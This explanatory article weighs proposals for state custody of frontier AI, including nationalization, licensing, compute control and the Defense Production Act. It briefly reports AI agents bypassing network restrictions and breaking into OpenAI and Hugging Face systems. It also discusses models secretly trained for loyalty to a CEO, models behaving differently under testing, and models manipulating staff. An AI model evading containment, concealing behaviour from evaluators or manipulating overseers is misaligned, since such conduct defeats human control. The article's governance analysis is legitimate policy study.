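# State Custody of Advanced AI: Safety Proposal and Capture Risk

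## What it means to hold custody of an AI system

State custody of advanced AI means that a national government holds some or all of the power to decide who may build, keep, and use the most capable AI systems. Supporters think that private companies competing for customers and investors cannot run such systems safely. Critics answer that the government's power would end up serving the companies it supervises or the officials in charge, rather than the public.

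The argument concerns a small number of systems called frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Only a few companies, among them Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, can build one. Some writers include danger in the definition. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) uses "frontier AI" for highly capable models that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The difference matters to anyone drafting a law, because a rule that covers only the leading models will stop covering last year's model when a better one appears, even though the older model is as dangerous as before.

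A developer trains a model by running text, code and images through an enormous network of numbers and repeatedly adjusting the numbers to improve the network's output. The final numbers are the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Compute is the computing power used to train and run a model, and developers measure training compute in FLOP, a count of arithmetic operations. Training a frontier model takes vastly more compute than running a copy of it, so a thief who could never have trained the model may still be able to use it.

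### Why weights are unlike uranium

Proposals for custody borrow heavily from the nuclear age. Hatz found 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Custody of uranium is physical, with guards to protect the material and inspectors who can detect a theft by weighing what remains. But a thief can copy model weights and leave the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) also points out that weights, unlike nuclear capability, can spread around the world within hours.

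Cheating is also harder to detect with AI than with uranium enrichment. Enrichment centrifuges scatter distinctive particles that inspectors can detect from some distance away. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, sees no obvious equivalent for AI.

The closest equivalent to uranium in AI is the chip. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compare chips to uranium and training to enrichment because both processes depend on an input that is hard to make and that a government might be able to control. They concede that the comparison is loose. Chips are where training happens, while data is the material being processed. And nothing in nuclear history resembles a developer publishing its weights for anyone to download. A government can therefore physically secure a data centre much as it would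 an enrichment plant, but keeping custody of the weights requires keeping them secret.

The American government ran the atomic bomb project from the start, whereas private companies built frontier AI. A government that wants custody of frontier AI therefore has to take some power over it away from a company.

### Five powers

Custody of an AI system means effective power over it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) counts people as being in control only if they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and stop or limit what is happening while that can still change the outcome. By that test, an auditor who can only publish a report has no control. Custody consists of five powers: to train a model, to hold its weights, to release it, to use it and to shut it down. One body can hold all five, but usually none does.

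Whoever holds the power to train a model decides whether it will exist. This is the only power over a model that anyone can exercise before there is a model to steal.

Holding the weights means having them on machines one controls, but developers often rent their machines from cloud companies. Amazon's cloud business reportedly took worries about Anthropic's model Fable 5 to American officials, according to *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 analysis in The Cairo Review. The analysis suggests that cloud companies may become regulators of a sort, simply because the models run in their data centers.

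Release authority is the power to decide whether a model may be deployed, and to whom. Anthropic exercised it over Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, by giving access only to selected technology companies and organizations that look after critical software. An organization can use a model without having this authority. The US National Security Agency reportedly used Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, though it neither built nor owned the model. Customers with access to a model also don't necessarily get to decide how to use it, and the Pentagon and Anthropic had a dispute over this in early 2026.

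The last power is to shut a model down, which a government can do without owning anything. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) explains that Anthropic switched both models off for everybody because it could not sort its users by nationality in real time.

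All of this assumes that the weights stay private. Once a developer publishes them, anyone with enough chips can run the model, and no single party can shut it down. A government that steps in after that can still control who trains the next model, and perhaps who gets the chips to run this one, but it can no longer have most of the powers that custody involves.

The main proposals give the five powers to different people. The table shows each proposal in its pure form, but real proposals tend to combine two or three.

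| Proposal | Train | Hold the weights | Release | Use | Shut down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalization | State | State | State | State, and anyone it admits | State |
| Licensing | Company, with a permit | Company, under security rules | Company, once the regulator agrees | Company and customers, within the licence | Company, or the regulator by revoking the licence |
| Compute control | Company, if the state lets it have the chips | Company | Company | Company and customers | Company; the state only by cutting off chips |
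| International custody | International body | International body | International body | Member states, on agreed terms | International body |
| Independent custody | Company | Company, or an outside custodian | Company, unless the custodian objects | Company and customers | Company or custodian |

Two of the rows cover a wide range. International custody could mean something like the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for nations to surrender all dangerous nuclear activities to one international organization. It could also mean a club of allies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a US-led partnership that might in time conduct most of the largest training runs, which would cut the number of frontier projects "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". A country outside the partnership would probably see little difference between it and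 American state custody.

Independent custody can involve much less control than the word "custody" suggests. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a supervisor outside the company with the authority to stop a system, but they would let companies keep building and selling models. They argue that different parties now hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, with nothing connecting them.

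### Control without ownership

Nationalization ordinarily means that a government takes ownership of a company or its assets. Soft nationalization is growing government control over companies that remain privately owned. The term entered the AI debate in 2024 in response to forecasts of a new Manhattan Project, a centralized, government-led project that would replace the competing developers.

The government can control an AI company in many ways. The lightest measures are asking for reports on large training runs or stationing a permanent liaison inside the company. Stronger measures are requiring approval before a large run starts, vetting customers, requiring security clearances for researchers or classifying their work. The strongest are appointing directors or holding a "golden share", which carries a veto over major decisions.

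In ordinary times, a government will probably take this softer course, because it mostly wants particular things from frontier AI, such as secure networks, military uses and a lead over its rivals, and can get them without buying some of the most valuable companies in the world. The Cairo Review adds that a takeover would start disputes over compensation, liability, antitrust and the constitution that would be hard to settle quickly. These reasons are weaker in the situation that most worries supporters of custody, because a government that believed a company was about to build something uncontrollable would probably act first and argue about compensation afterwards.

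The term "soft nationalization" is also too broad, since it could describe most industries that have inspectors and reporting rules. A better test is whether any of the five powers has moved to the government, which makes a duty to report a training run ordinary regulation. A government veto over release does transfer one of the powers completely, even if the government never buys a share.

The Cairo Review sets out the path it considers most likely for the United States, in stages:

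1. Visibility. Developers report large training runs, computing clusters and incidents, and officials evaluate the models.
2. Conditional permission. The government gains a say over some training runs and deployments, over who counts as a trusted user, and over the release of weights.
3. Operational integration. Companies develop models for classified work, selected models run in secure facilities, and the government directs some of the companies' capacity and gives them priority for chips and power.
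4. Ownership, and only if the earlier stages fail to give the government what it expects, or if a crisis intervenes.

State custody could come sooner if a model crosses a widely recognized threshold of danger, officials learn about a major training run too late, the military comes to depend on frontier models, or there is a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough.

Events have not strictly followed the order of the stages. By early 2026, Anthropic had already put its Claude models into classified government settings, which belongs to operational integration, while Washington still had no settled procedure for permitting or refusing a release. Talk of ownership has also come early. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that in June 2026 both President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders were floating partial government ownership of AI companies.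 A minority stake would bring the government money and perhaps influence, but would not necessarily give it any of the five powers. The stages are therefore more useful as a list of forms that control can take than as a timetable.

China shows that a state can control AI companies without owning them. Beijing can steer its AI companies through model registration, procurement, the allocation of compute and direct administrative instructions, and the Cairo Review concludes that it therefore has less need to seize them. Beijing also has a reason not to seize them, since a laboratory that answered mainly to bureaucrats might lose its best researchers.

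### Accident, misuse and capture

Accident risk is the chance of serious harm that nobody intended, including loss of control over an AI system. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) bypassed network restrictions during OpenAI's internal training and tests. They broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No person directed the individual steps, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Misuse is the deliberate use of a system to do harm, whether by a criminal, a company or a government.

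The body that is supposed to prevent these things can itself be captured. In industry capture, a public body comes to serve the companies it supervises instead of the public. In political capture, officials use a public power for their own or their faction's ends. A remedy for one kind can increase the risk of the other. For example, close ministerial control may protect an agency from capture by the companies but expose it to capture by the minister.

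It can be very hard for outsiders to tell why a government has blocked the release of a new model. Its experts may have found a flaw that would have led to a disaster, a rival company may have friends in the agency, or the developer's chief executive may have annoyed the president. In all three cases, the public sees the same letter citing national security.

The Fable 5 order drew interpretations of this kind. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about the model (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Cody's article presents the order as part of an attack on the company. Anthropic, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), called the order a misunderstanding and complained that the letter gave no specifics.

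Outsiders can judge a decision somewhat better if officials show their evidence to someone independent and apply a published test to every company. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the law to set out a transparent process for doing so. In August 2026, the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing models, but it had still not published it in September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Even a published test would leave room for doubt, because officials can have mixed motives. An agency can find a real flaw in a critic's model without ever checking an ally's model for the same flaw.

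### Where things stand, and what divides the positions

As of December 2026, private companies own the leading American frontier models and don't need a federal licence to train or release one. The June 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register) provides only for voluntary government access before release and disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing. Six companies have made a voluntary pledge to the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

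Whether governments should go further depends mostly on four questions:

- Would frontier models cause fewer accidents if a state owned them or licensed their developers?
- Would the companies capture the public body that was meant to control them?
- Would governments misuse the systems they held, against their own citizens or against other countries?
- Would state custody slow the race between developers and between countries, and would it keep the weights from thieves?

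## The case for state ownership or a single government project

Taking over the AI companies, or replacing them with a single government project, would give the state all five powers over frontier models. The safety argument for doing this has five premises:

1. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. The companies that build it would not bear the full cost.
3. Competition makes them cut corners.
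4. A company with a large enough lead could escape public control.
5. Only a state has the authority and the security to hold such a system.

The case for government control depends mostly on the last claim. Someone could accept all the earlier claims and still prefer a licensing agency or an international body, because those claims argue only against leaving advanced AI to private companies.

### Danger, and who pays for it

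Barnett and Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit, write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that they expect developers to build systems that outdo people at every strategically important activity before anyone knows how to control them. They think humanity would then, by default, lose control and probably die out. They also worry about terrorists with biological weapons, war between great powers, and an authoritarian regime that AI makes permanent.

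Many informed people do not expect this. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, predict that AGI (AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do) will be a general-purpose technology rather than a "wonder weapon". The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats demands for state control as something every technological revolution produces. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, also acknowledges that there is little scientific consensus on how hard it will be to make very capable systems do what their developers intend.

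If nobody can undo a loss of control over AI, even a modest probability of one would justify giving somebody the power to stop a developer. The size of that probability still matters, because nationalization has dangers of its own. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, cites Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. If that estimate is about right, a government could reasonably accept a great deal of disruption to reduce the risk, though it probably couldn't if the true figure were one in a million.

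By standard economic reasoning, a company that weighs only its own gains and losses will accept more risk than the public would, because its shareholders can lose only what they invested, while a disaster could cost strangers many times what the company is worth. Ackerman's example is a draft bill that Anthropic promoted in October 2026. Under the bill, regulators would block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage. Ackerman reads this as permission to kill up to 50 people. That seems unfair, since a threshold for blocking a release doesn't legalize the harm below it. But the bill does show a company proposing how much risk other people should bear before the government steps in.

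The usual remedy is to let victims sue. A 2026 draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn would allow the federal government, the states and private parties to sue developers, according to her *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. Liability works well when a company can afford to pay for the harm it causes. It works badly when the damages exceed what the company can pay, and not at all when a disaster leaves nobody to sue. But the officials running a state project wouldn't personally pay for a disaster either, and voters could remove them only afterwards. The mismatch between who makes the decisions and who bears the losses is therefore a good reason for some outside control, but a weaker reason for state ownership.

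### Competition and the runaway company

Supporters of nationalization can point out that the founders of OpenAI, and later those of Anthropic, feared unrestrained corporate development of AI and presented themselves as the ones to trust. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argue that market incentives then turned each into the kind of company its founders had warned about. This can happen even when founders are sincere. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. A single government project could set one threshold for pausing, and no domestic competitor would gain by ignoring it.

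A US national project would still have foreign competitors. Barnett and Scher rate the main risks under several possible futures, and they rate the risk of losing control "high" both for such a project and for today's lightly regulated market. Under a national project, the risk of misuse falls from high to low because fewer people could get hold of the models, but the risks of war and of permanent bad government rise from middling to high. These ratings are judgements, and Barnett and Scher favor an international halt. But they share the fears that motivate nationalization, and they still don't think it would make an accident much less likely.

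A supporter can reply that a government well ahead of its rivals could slow down to work on safety, which a company a few weeks ahead could not do without risking its lead. Whether the government would have such a lead, or would use it that way, depends on how other countries react.

*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra 2026) gives the best account of how a private company might escape control altogether. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the past couple of years, which keeps any one of them replaceable. Cotra worries that a lead of a few months will matter much more once AI greatly speeds up AI research. If research went ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace, and the leader's systems could be far beyond anything its competitors or the government have.

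From there Cotra sees two ways for the company to gain unaccountable power. It could secretly train its AI to be loyal to the chief executive, then sell it to the police and the military, who would come to depend on it. The public might then have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". Or the company could keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons that threaten the US military. All of this requires AI progress to accelerate quickly, because gradual progress would give rivals and governments time to catch up.

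Cotra concludes that private companies should not have the power of nation states, but not that a state should own them. She proposes two remedies. Companies would have to sell any model they use internally, so that nobody has exclusive access to the best one. They would also have to train models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train in a different loyalty. A third party would have to check compliance with both requirements, and Cotra doesn't say who that should be. She also considers keeping several companies level with each other, but points out that a tight race leaves less time for safety work.

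Her argument supports nationalization only with the added premise that the power would be safer with the government than with the company. The lead that would let a chief executive overpower the state would also let whoever ran a state project overpower everyone else.

### Why a state?

A government can order other developers to stop, classify dangerous research and negotiate with Beijing, and no company can do any of this. The security argument for state ownership is less clear. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that companies may be unable to keep model weights from a determined foreign state without government assistance. But a government could help guard a private data centre without owning it. Governments also get hacked. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) counts 159 successful intrusions between 2010 and 2014 at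 the Department of Energy, which oversees the nuclear arsenal.

A government that seized a company could also get much less than it expected. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard raises the problem of tacit knowledge, the know-how that researchers have never written down. The state can take the weights and the buildings, but it can't easily make resentful researchers do their best work, and many of them could leave. This would be a serious problem for a project meant to beat China, but a supporter of nationalization who mainly fears an accident might even welcome a slower project, provided that the people who left didn't start again somewhere else.

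### Four versions

The best-known version of the case appeared in 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. One essay, "The Project", forecast that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because no startup could handle superintelligence. Aschenbrenner also recommended this, and he expected the arrangement to resemble the Pentagon's dealings with defense contractors more than outright confiscation. As of December 2026, no such project exists.

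That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress establish a program modeled on the Manhattan Project. Barnett and Scher later developed Aschenbrenner's account, together with one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, into a fuller scenario in which the United States races ahead and then establishes control over AI development worldwide. To succeed, the project would have to do six things, each of which might be manageable on its own: keep its lead, keep the technology from terrorists, avoid a war, avoid building a system it couldn't control, turn its lead into a decisive advantage over everyone else, and prevent anyone inside the project from seizing power.

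Chessen and Martell object mostly to the secrecy. They think a classified, military-led project would destroy public trust and provoke the militarized race with China that Washington should want to avoid. They would rather copy the Apollo program, which was public and civilian. It cost about as much as the Manhattan Project, roughly 0.4% of national output a year, or $100 billion a year today. Their program would pay for safety research, energy, data and a wider range of technical approaches. It would leave most of the five powers where they are, so it is better seen as an alternative to state custody than a milder form of it.

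Schneier and Sanders, by contrast, call AGI a "fanciful" goal and worry that OpenAI and Anthropic might never make a profit. Frontier models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, while Chinese and open-source developers give away models nearly as good. If investors give up on the companies, Schneier and Sanders want the government to step in. Publicly run laboratories, modeled on the national labs, would develop the models. Local or regional utilities would own the computing and sell it under strict regulation, much as they do water and electricity. Researchers would earn civil service pay, and those unwilling to accept it could work elsewhere.

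This is a plan for a public service, and it fits the safety argument poorly. A company close to building a dangerously powerful system would probably be attracting investors, not losing them, so the government would tend to take over at the wrong time. Schneier and Sanders also want the most important models to be "open". If that means publishing the weights, the government would give up custody soon after acquiring it. They can fairly reply that accidents were never their main concern, and that a laboratory with no shareholders would have less reason to hurry.

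Ackerman wants the government to take the AI companies now and pay nothing for them. He thinks a weapon of mass destruction can't stay in the hands of oligarchs. When readers took his October 2026 column for a bailout plan, he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing and consider themselves lucky. He sees this as a question of sovereignty, of whether the people or a few rich men are in charge. His argument holds even if the companies are exaggerating the danger, because outsiders can't tell whether they are building an extinction machine or committing fraud, and either is a reason not to trust them. It is much weaker support for the claim that the government would run the systems more safely.

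### How the United States could do it

The simplest legal route is to buy the companies, but it would be expensive. Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, nearly twice the $200 billion research budget that Schneier and Sanders say Congress manages. Their plan would cost much less because the government would buy after a collapse. Congress would have to appropriate the money in either case. Lawfare has reported that even the legal basis for the Defense Department's smaller equity stakes is in dispute.

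Congress could also pass a law taking over the companies. The Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes, which is a large obstacle to Ackerman's version. No bill before Congress in 2025 or early 2026 went nearly that far, although one mentioned nationalization. The Cairo Review attributes the words "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" to Blackburn's March 2026 draft, but they appeared earlier in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. Blackburn's draft has an Energy Department program with the same name, and the Foundation for American Innovation reports that it directs the department to study nationalizing AI laboratories, so the draft probably took the idea from the earlier bill.

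The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require the Energy Department to test advanced models and develop options for Congress in case artificial superintelligence "seems likely to arise". The department would have to consider nationalization as one of those options, but the bill would not authorize anyone to seize a company.

Other parts of the bill, which cover any system trained with more than 10^26 operations, would have more immediate effects. The developer would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and could not deploy the system without complying. Violations would cost at least $1 million a day. These provisions get less attention than the word "nationalization", but they would transfer custody by giving the government copies of the weights and some say over release.

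The third route is the Defense Production Act, a law that Congress passed in 1950 to boost production for the Korean War. Ackerman calls it the lever of victory. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a report from Georgetown University's research center CSET, notes that some people see the Act as a way to "nationalize" industry. Agencies usually use it to place priority orders, which suppliers must fill before their commercial customers' orders, as the law firm Baker Donelson explains in *The Defense Production Act*. President Biden used the Act in 2023 to make AI developers report safety tests and large computing clusters.

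Hastings-Woodhouse describes a much more ambitious reading of the Act, in which a president might send nearly all advanced computing to a government project. The Act allows the president to compel companies to accept national defense contracts, and to control the distribution of the materials, services and facilities that the effort needs. Companies would keep their offices, staff and existing models, but couldn't get the chips to train new frontier models. The government would then control training across the country without owning any of the companies. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a literal reading of the Act appears to allow this, but adds that its feasibility is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

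History gives some reason for doubt. The original Act let the government requisition property, with compensation, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court had ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. Taking all of an industry's computing isn't quite the same as taking its factories, but a judge might well doubt that the difference matters.

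In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which was resisting the Pentagon's terms because it didn't want its models used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until the end of the week to accept. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, found that the legal answer depended on what the government was demanding, and that the law's ambiguities "cut both ways". The question went unresolved because the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk instead, as jhallard recounts. The Act is also temporary, so a project that relied on it would need Congress to keep renewing it. Congress extended it twice in late 2025, the second time only to 30 September 2026.

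### What a cautious government project would need

Most proposals for nationalization include little about what happens after the takeover. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development, but asks how to make a centralized project less dangerous if it does. Hastings-Woodhouse announces four priorities for the design but describes only three: keep assessing how hard it is to control systems smarter than people, keep the option of giving up the race, and plan from the start for what happens after AGI arrives. Most of the seven safety features that follow don't require state ownership, though Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't sort them that way.

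| Safety feature | What it involves | Does it need state ownership? |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Reports on dangerous capabilities, an emergency channel to the president, protection for dissenters | No; a law could require it of companies |
| Pause protocols | Staff can stop a training run; developers must prove safety at set checkpoints | No, but competition makes pausing costly |
| Board oversight | Technical experts can forbid a training run or an internal use | No; Congress could give a regulator this power |
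| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks safety practices, another estimates the risk of catastrophe | Mostly no; a special inspector general would need a federal program to inspect |
| Geopolitics division | Intelligence on foreign projects, plans for crises | No, though it needs a government |
| Verification project | Tools for checking that countries obey an AI treaty | No; it would sit outside the main project |
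| Automated research plan | Limits on how far AI systems may speed up AI research | No, but competition makes limits costly |

The pause protocols are the most detailed part of the proposal. Any member of the technical staff who suspected an imminent danger could halt a training run by telling one designated colleague, whom the project would keep away from the AI in case it had learned to manipulate people. This is modelled on Toyota's production line, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the line. Longer pauses would need more senior approval, and the board would have the final say. The president could also order a halt, but only through the same colleague, because a data centre cut off from outside networks can't have a remote switch.

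The project would also pause before training, after the main stage of training, before using the model internally, and before giving it access to more systems or data. At each pause, developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that it is safe to continue, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree before work resumed.

Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed board borrows from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. That body's five members need recognized expertise and Senate confirmation, and no more than three can belong to one party. The Energy Department can reject its recommendations, whereas the AI board's decisions would bind the project on technical safety, but not on what the government does with its models. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that the line between the two is blurry, since fear of a rival could easily affect how much risk looks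 acceptable.

That fear is also why the geopolitics division would be separate from the people building AGI, who might exaggerate foreign progress to justify going faster. Several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made them less cautious. The division would prepare for a Chinese breakthrough, stolen weights, threats of war, and a coup by insiders, a danger that a single project makes worse.

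State ownership would help most with pausing and with limiting automated research, because a company that did either alone would soon fall behind its competitors. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that if AI made research 30 times faster, people might need to do 30 times as much checking to keep up, and proposes a hard limit on the acceleration. A binding rule for every domestic developer would remove much of this competitive disadvantage without a change of owner. The main advantages of a government project over a well-enforced rule are that the government would have one organization to watch instead of several and wouldn't have to rely on companies to report honestly.

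Hastings-Woodhouse also concedes that nobody yet knows how to write a convincing safety case for systems much more capable than today's. A project that followed the rules would therefore have to stop, perhaps for a long time, and Hastings-Woodhouse thinks it should accept the delay. But the US-China commission asked for a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. A president who had started the project for that purpose and then heard that China was catching up would probably want to remove the board's veto first.

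## The case for state licensing of private developers

Under licensing, companies would keep their frontier models but need approval from a separate public agency before releasing one or, in stricter versions, before training one. A president could still pressure the agency, but at least its staff would not be the people competing to build the most advanced models.

Drug companies already work under a rule like this. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for applying the rule to AI, begins with a medicine that an American company put on sale in 1937 after checking its flavor, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. It killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety before sale, though the Food and Drug Administration had only 60 days to object. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress gave the agency 180 days and made companies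 show that their drugs worked.

### How approval regulation would work

Approval regulation is any scheme in which a company can't sell a product, or sometimes even develop it, until a regulator has approved it on the basis of experiments. *Certified Safe* adapts the process that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to certify new types of aircraft, and imagines a "Federal AI Administration" inside the Energy Department. The process has six steps:

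1. Application. A company must apply if it plans to train a model with more than a set amount of compute.
2. Permission to train. The company describes the model, gives a timetable and forecasts how capable the model will be at different points in training. The agency checks that the agreed safety and security measures are in place. If it refuses, training can't start.
3. Requirements. While the model trains under monitoring, the agency lists what the company must show before release. The company plans experiments to show each item.
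4. Testing. After training, the company presents its results. The agency verifies them and decides whether they satisfy the list.
5. Permission to release. The agency issues a "deployment card" that states the conditions under which the company may deploy the model, along with instructions for keeping it safe afterwards.
6. Recall. If dangerous behavior appears later, the agency can order the company to withdraw the model.

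The licensing process starts before training because a thief can steal the weights as soon as they exist, and because a company can use a dangerous model internally without releasing it. Developers' forecasts of a model's capabilities also give the agency a warning sign, since a developer whose model turns out much more capable than predicted doesn't understand it very well. *Certified Safe* allows that a first version of the law might cover only release, with permission to train added once models become more tempting to steal.

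The company produces most of the evidence, which is an obvious weakness. It could falsify results, release a different model from the one the agency approved, or secretly use an unapproved model internally. *Certified Safe* says enforcement remains a problem despite a good deal of work on it, and recommends better protection for whistleblowers.

The power to recall a product may matter more for AI than for drugs. Drug companies nearly always withdraw a dangerous product voluntarily, because continuing to sell it would ruin them. An AI developer might gain by keeping an unsafe model running, so the regulator would need something like the FAA's power to ground aircraft, which it used on Boeing's 737-9 MAX in 2024. *Certified Safe* also points out that a regulator with this power controls releases in practice, whatever the law calls it, since nobody wants to launch a product that the regulator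 will withdraw the next day.

Companies would need a way to appeal the loss of a license, and aviation law offers a precedent. The holder of a revoked certificate can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board and then to a federal court. The revocation is ordinarily on hold until the board decides, but in an emergency it takes effect at once. An AI regulator would probably need the emergency procedure often, because a model can do a lot of damage during a month of hearings.

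### What licensing gets without ownership

Licensing shifts the burden of proof from the government to the developer, which can't sell its model until it produces evidence that the model is safe. Without licensing, a government that wants to stop a release must find the danger itself, from outside the company, while the people who know the model best have a reason to keep quiet.

Licensing also removes much of the competitive disadvantage of being cautious, because every American developer has to pass the same tests. It avoids the compensation claims and the loss of researchers that a state takeover would bring.

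Licensing also separates building a model from judging its safety, an advantage that supporters of nationalization tend to overlook. In a state project, the government does both. A licensing agency didn't choose the design or promise a launch date, so it can refuse a model without admitting a mistake of its own.

In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, endorsed licensing in testimony to the Senate. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed it in a bipartisan framework the same year. A company's support is weak evidence that a rule would serve the public, since an expensive licence also protects it from new competitors.

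How much of the safety benefit licensing provides depends on the stage at which a company needs a licence. A licence required only for release would not address Cotra's concern that a company could keep its best systems to itself and use them to gain power. Requiring permission to train and supervising internal use would cover that case, but inspectors would have to be inside the company most of the time. The company would still hold the weights, and the government would rely on it to guard them.

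### What would prove a model safe?

*Certified Safe* chose the FAA as its model because of the agency's safety record. American commercial aviation had more than ten million flights a year and only two deaths between 2010 and the report's publication. A collision near Washington then killed 67 people in January 2025. The FAA can write a good list of requirements because engineers have spent a century finding out why aircraft crash, but nobody has a comparable list for frontier models.

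The agency would need a complete list of the ways a model could cause a disaster, and an experiment for each that could show the danger was absent. *Certified Safe* calls the difficulty of demonstrating safety perhaps the most troubling problem for the scheme. Suppose the agency requires that a model not help an amateur make a biological weapon. Testers can try thousands of requests and get no help, but this doesn't show that the next request will fail too. New behavior can also appear after release, when far more people use the model in far more ways. A model might also behave differently when it is being tested, unlike an aircraft under inspection.

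An agency that insisted on proof of safety would approve nothing, so the licence would amount to a ban. If it accepted the best evidence now available, it would approve models whose safety nobody had shown, and the public might trust its certificate too much. Which is worse depends on how dangerous the models are. Barnett and Scher, who want a halt anyway, would presumably be content with an agency that approved nothing. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely will see the same outcome as a good reason not to create the agency.

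The agency could ask for less than proof by comparing a new model with those already on the market and approving it if it added little danger. This is much easier to test, but each approved model would become the standard for the next, and a long series of small increases in danger could add up to a large one. The agency could also weigh risks against benefits. A bill introduced in the House in July 2026 does this by defining acceptable risk as the point where a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the probability and size of each. But informed people disagree about the probability of catastrophe by several orders of magnitude.

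The agency could also start with what it can already check: whether the weights are secure, and whether the company ran the tests it promised and can shut the model down. These checks would not certify a model as safe, but they would keep out the most careless developers. An agency with the power to refuse a license would also already be in place if the science of testing improved. These benefits are real, though too modest for someone who expects extinction.

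### What Washington considered in 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it three days later. The order creates a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The general public may get the model much later. Participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any licensing power.

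A May draft would have allowed up to 90 days of access, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), and some people in the industry wanted only 14. The order is also narrow, since the classified tests concern cyber capabilities. A model that was harmless to computer networks but very good at helping to design a biological virus might never qualify.

The order gave officials 60 days to design the testing framework. In early August they said it was finished, but would not reveal what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House went over it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, and planned to share the details only with participating companies.

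On 9 September, 28 organizations complained to the president in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They accepted that some parts might have to stay confidential, but argued that the government had a duty to disclose the framework's standards, requirements and structure. They also worried that rules only the largest companies had seen would put smaller developers at a disadvantage. The signatories included the Center for American Progress on the left, Americans for Prosperity on the right, and the R Street Institute, which opposes state control of AI altogether. The secrecy is hard to justify beyond technical details such as the questions on a hacking test, which could help someone cheat. That risk doesn't apply to publishing who decides, on what grounds and by what deadline.

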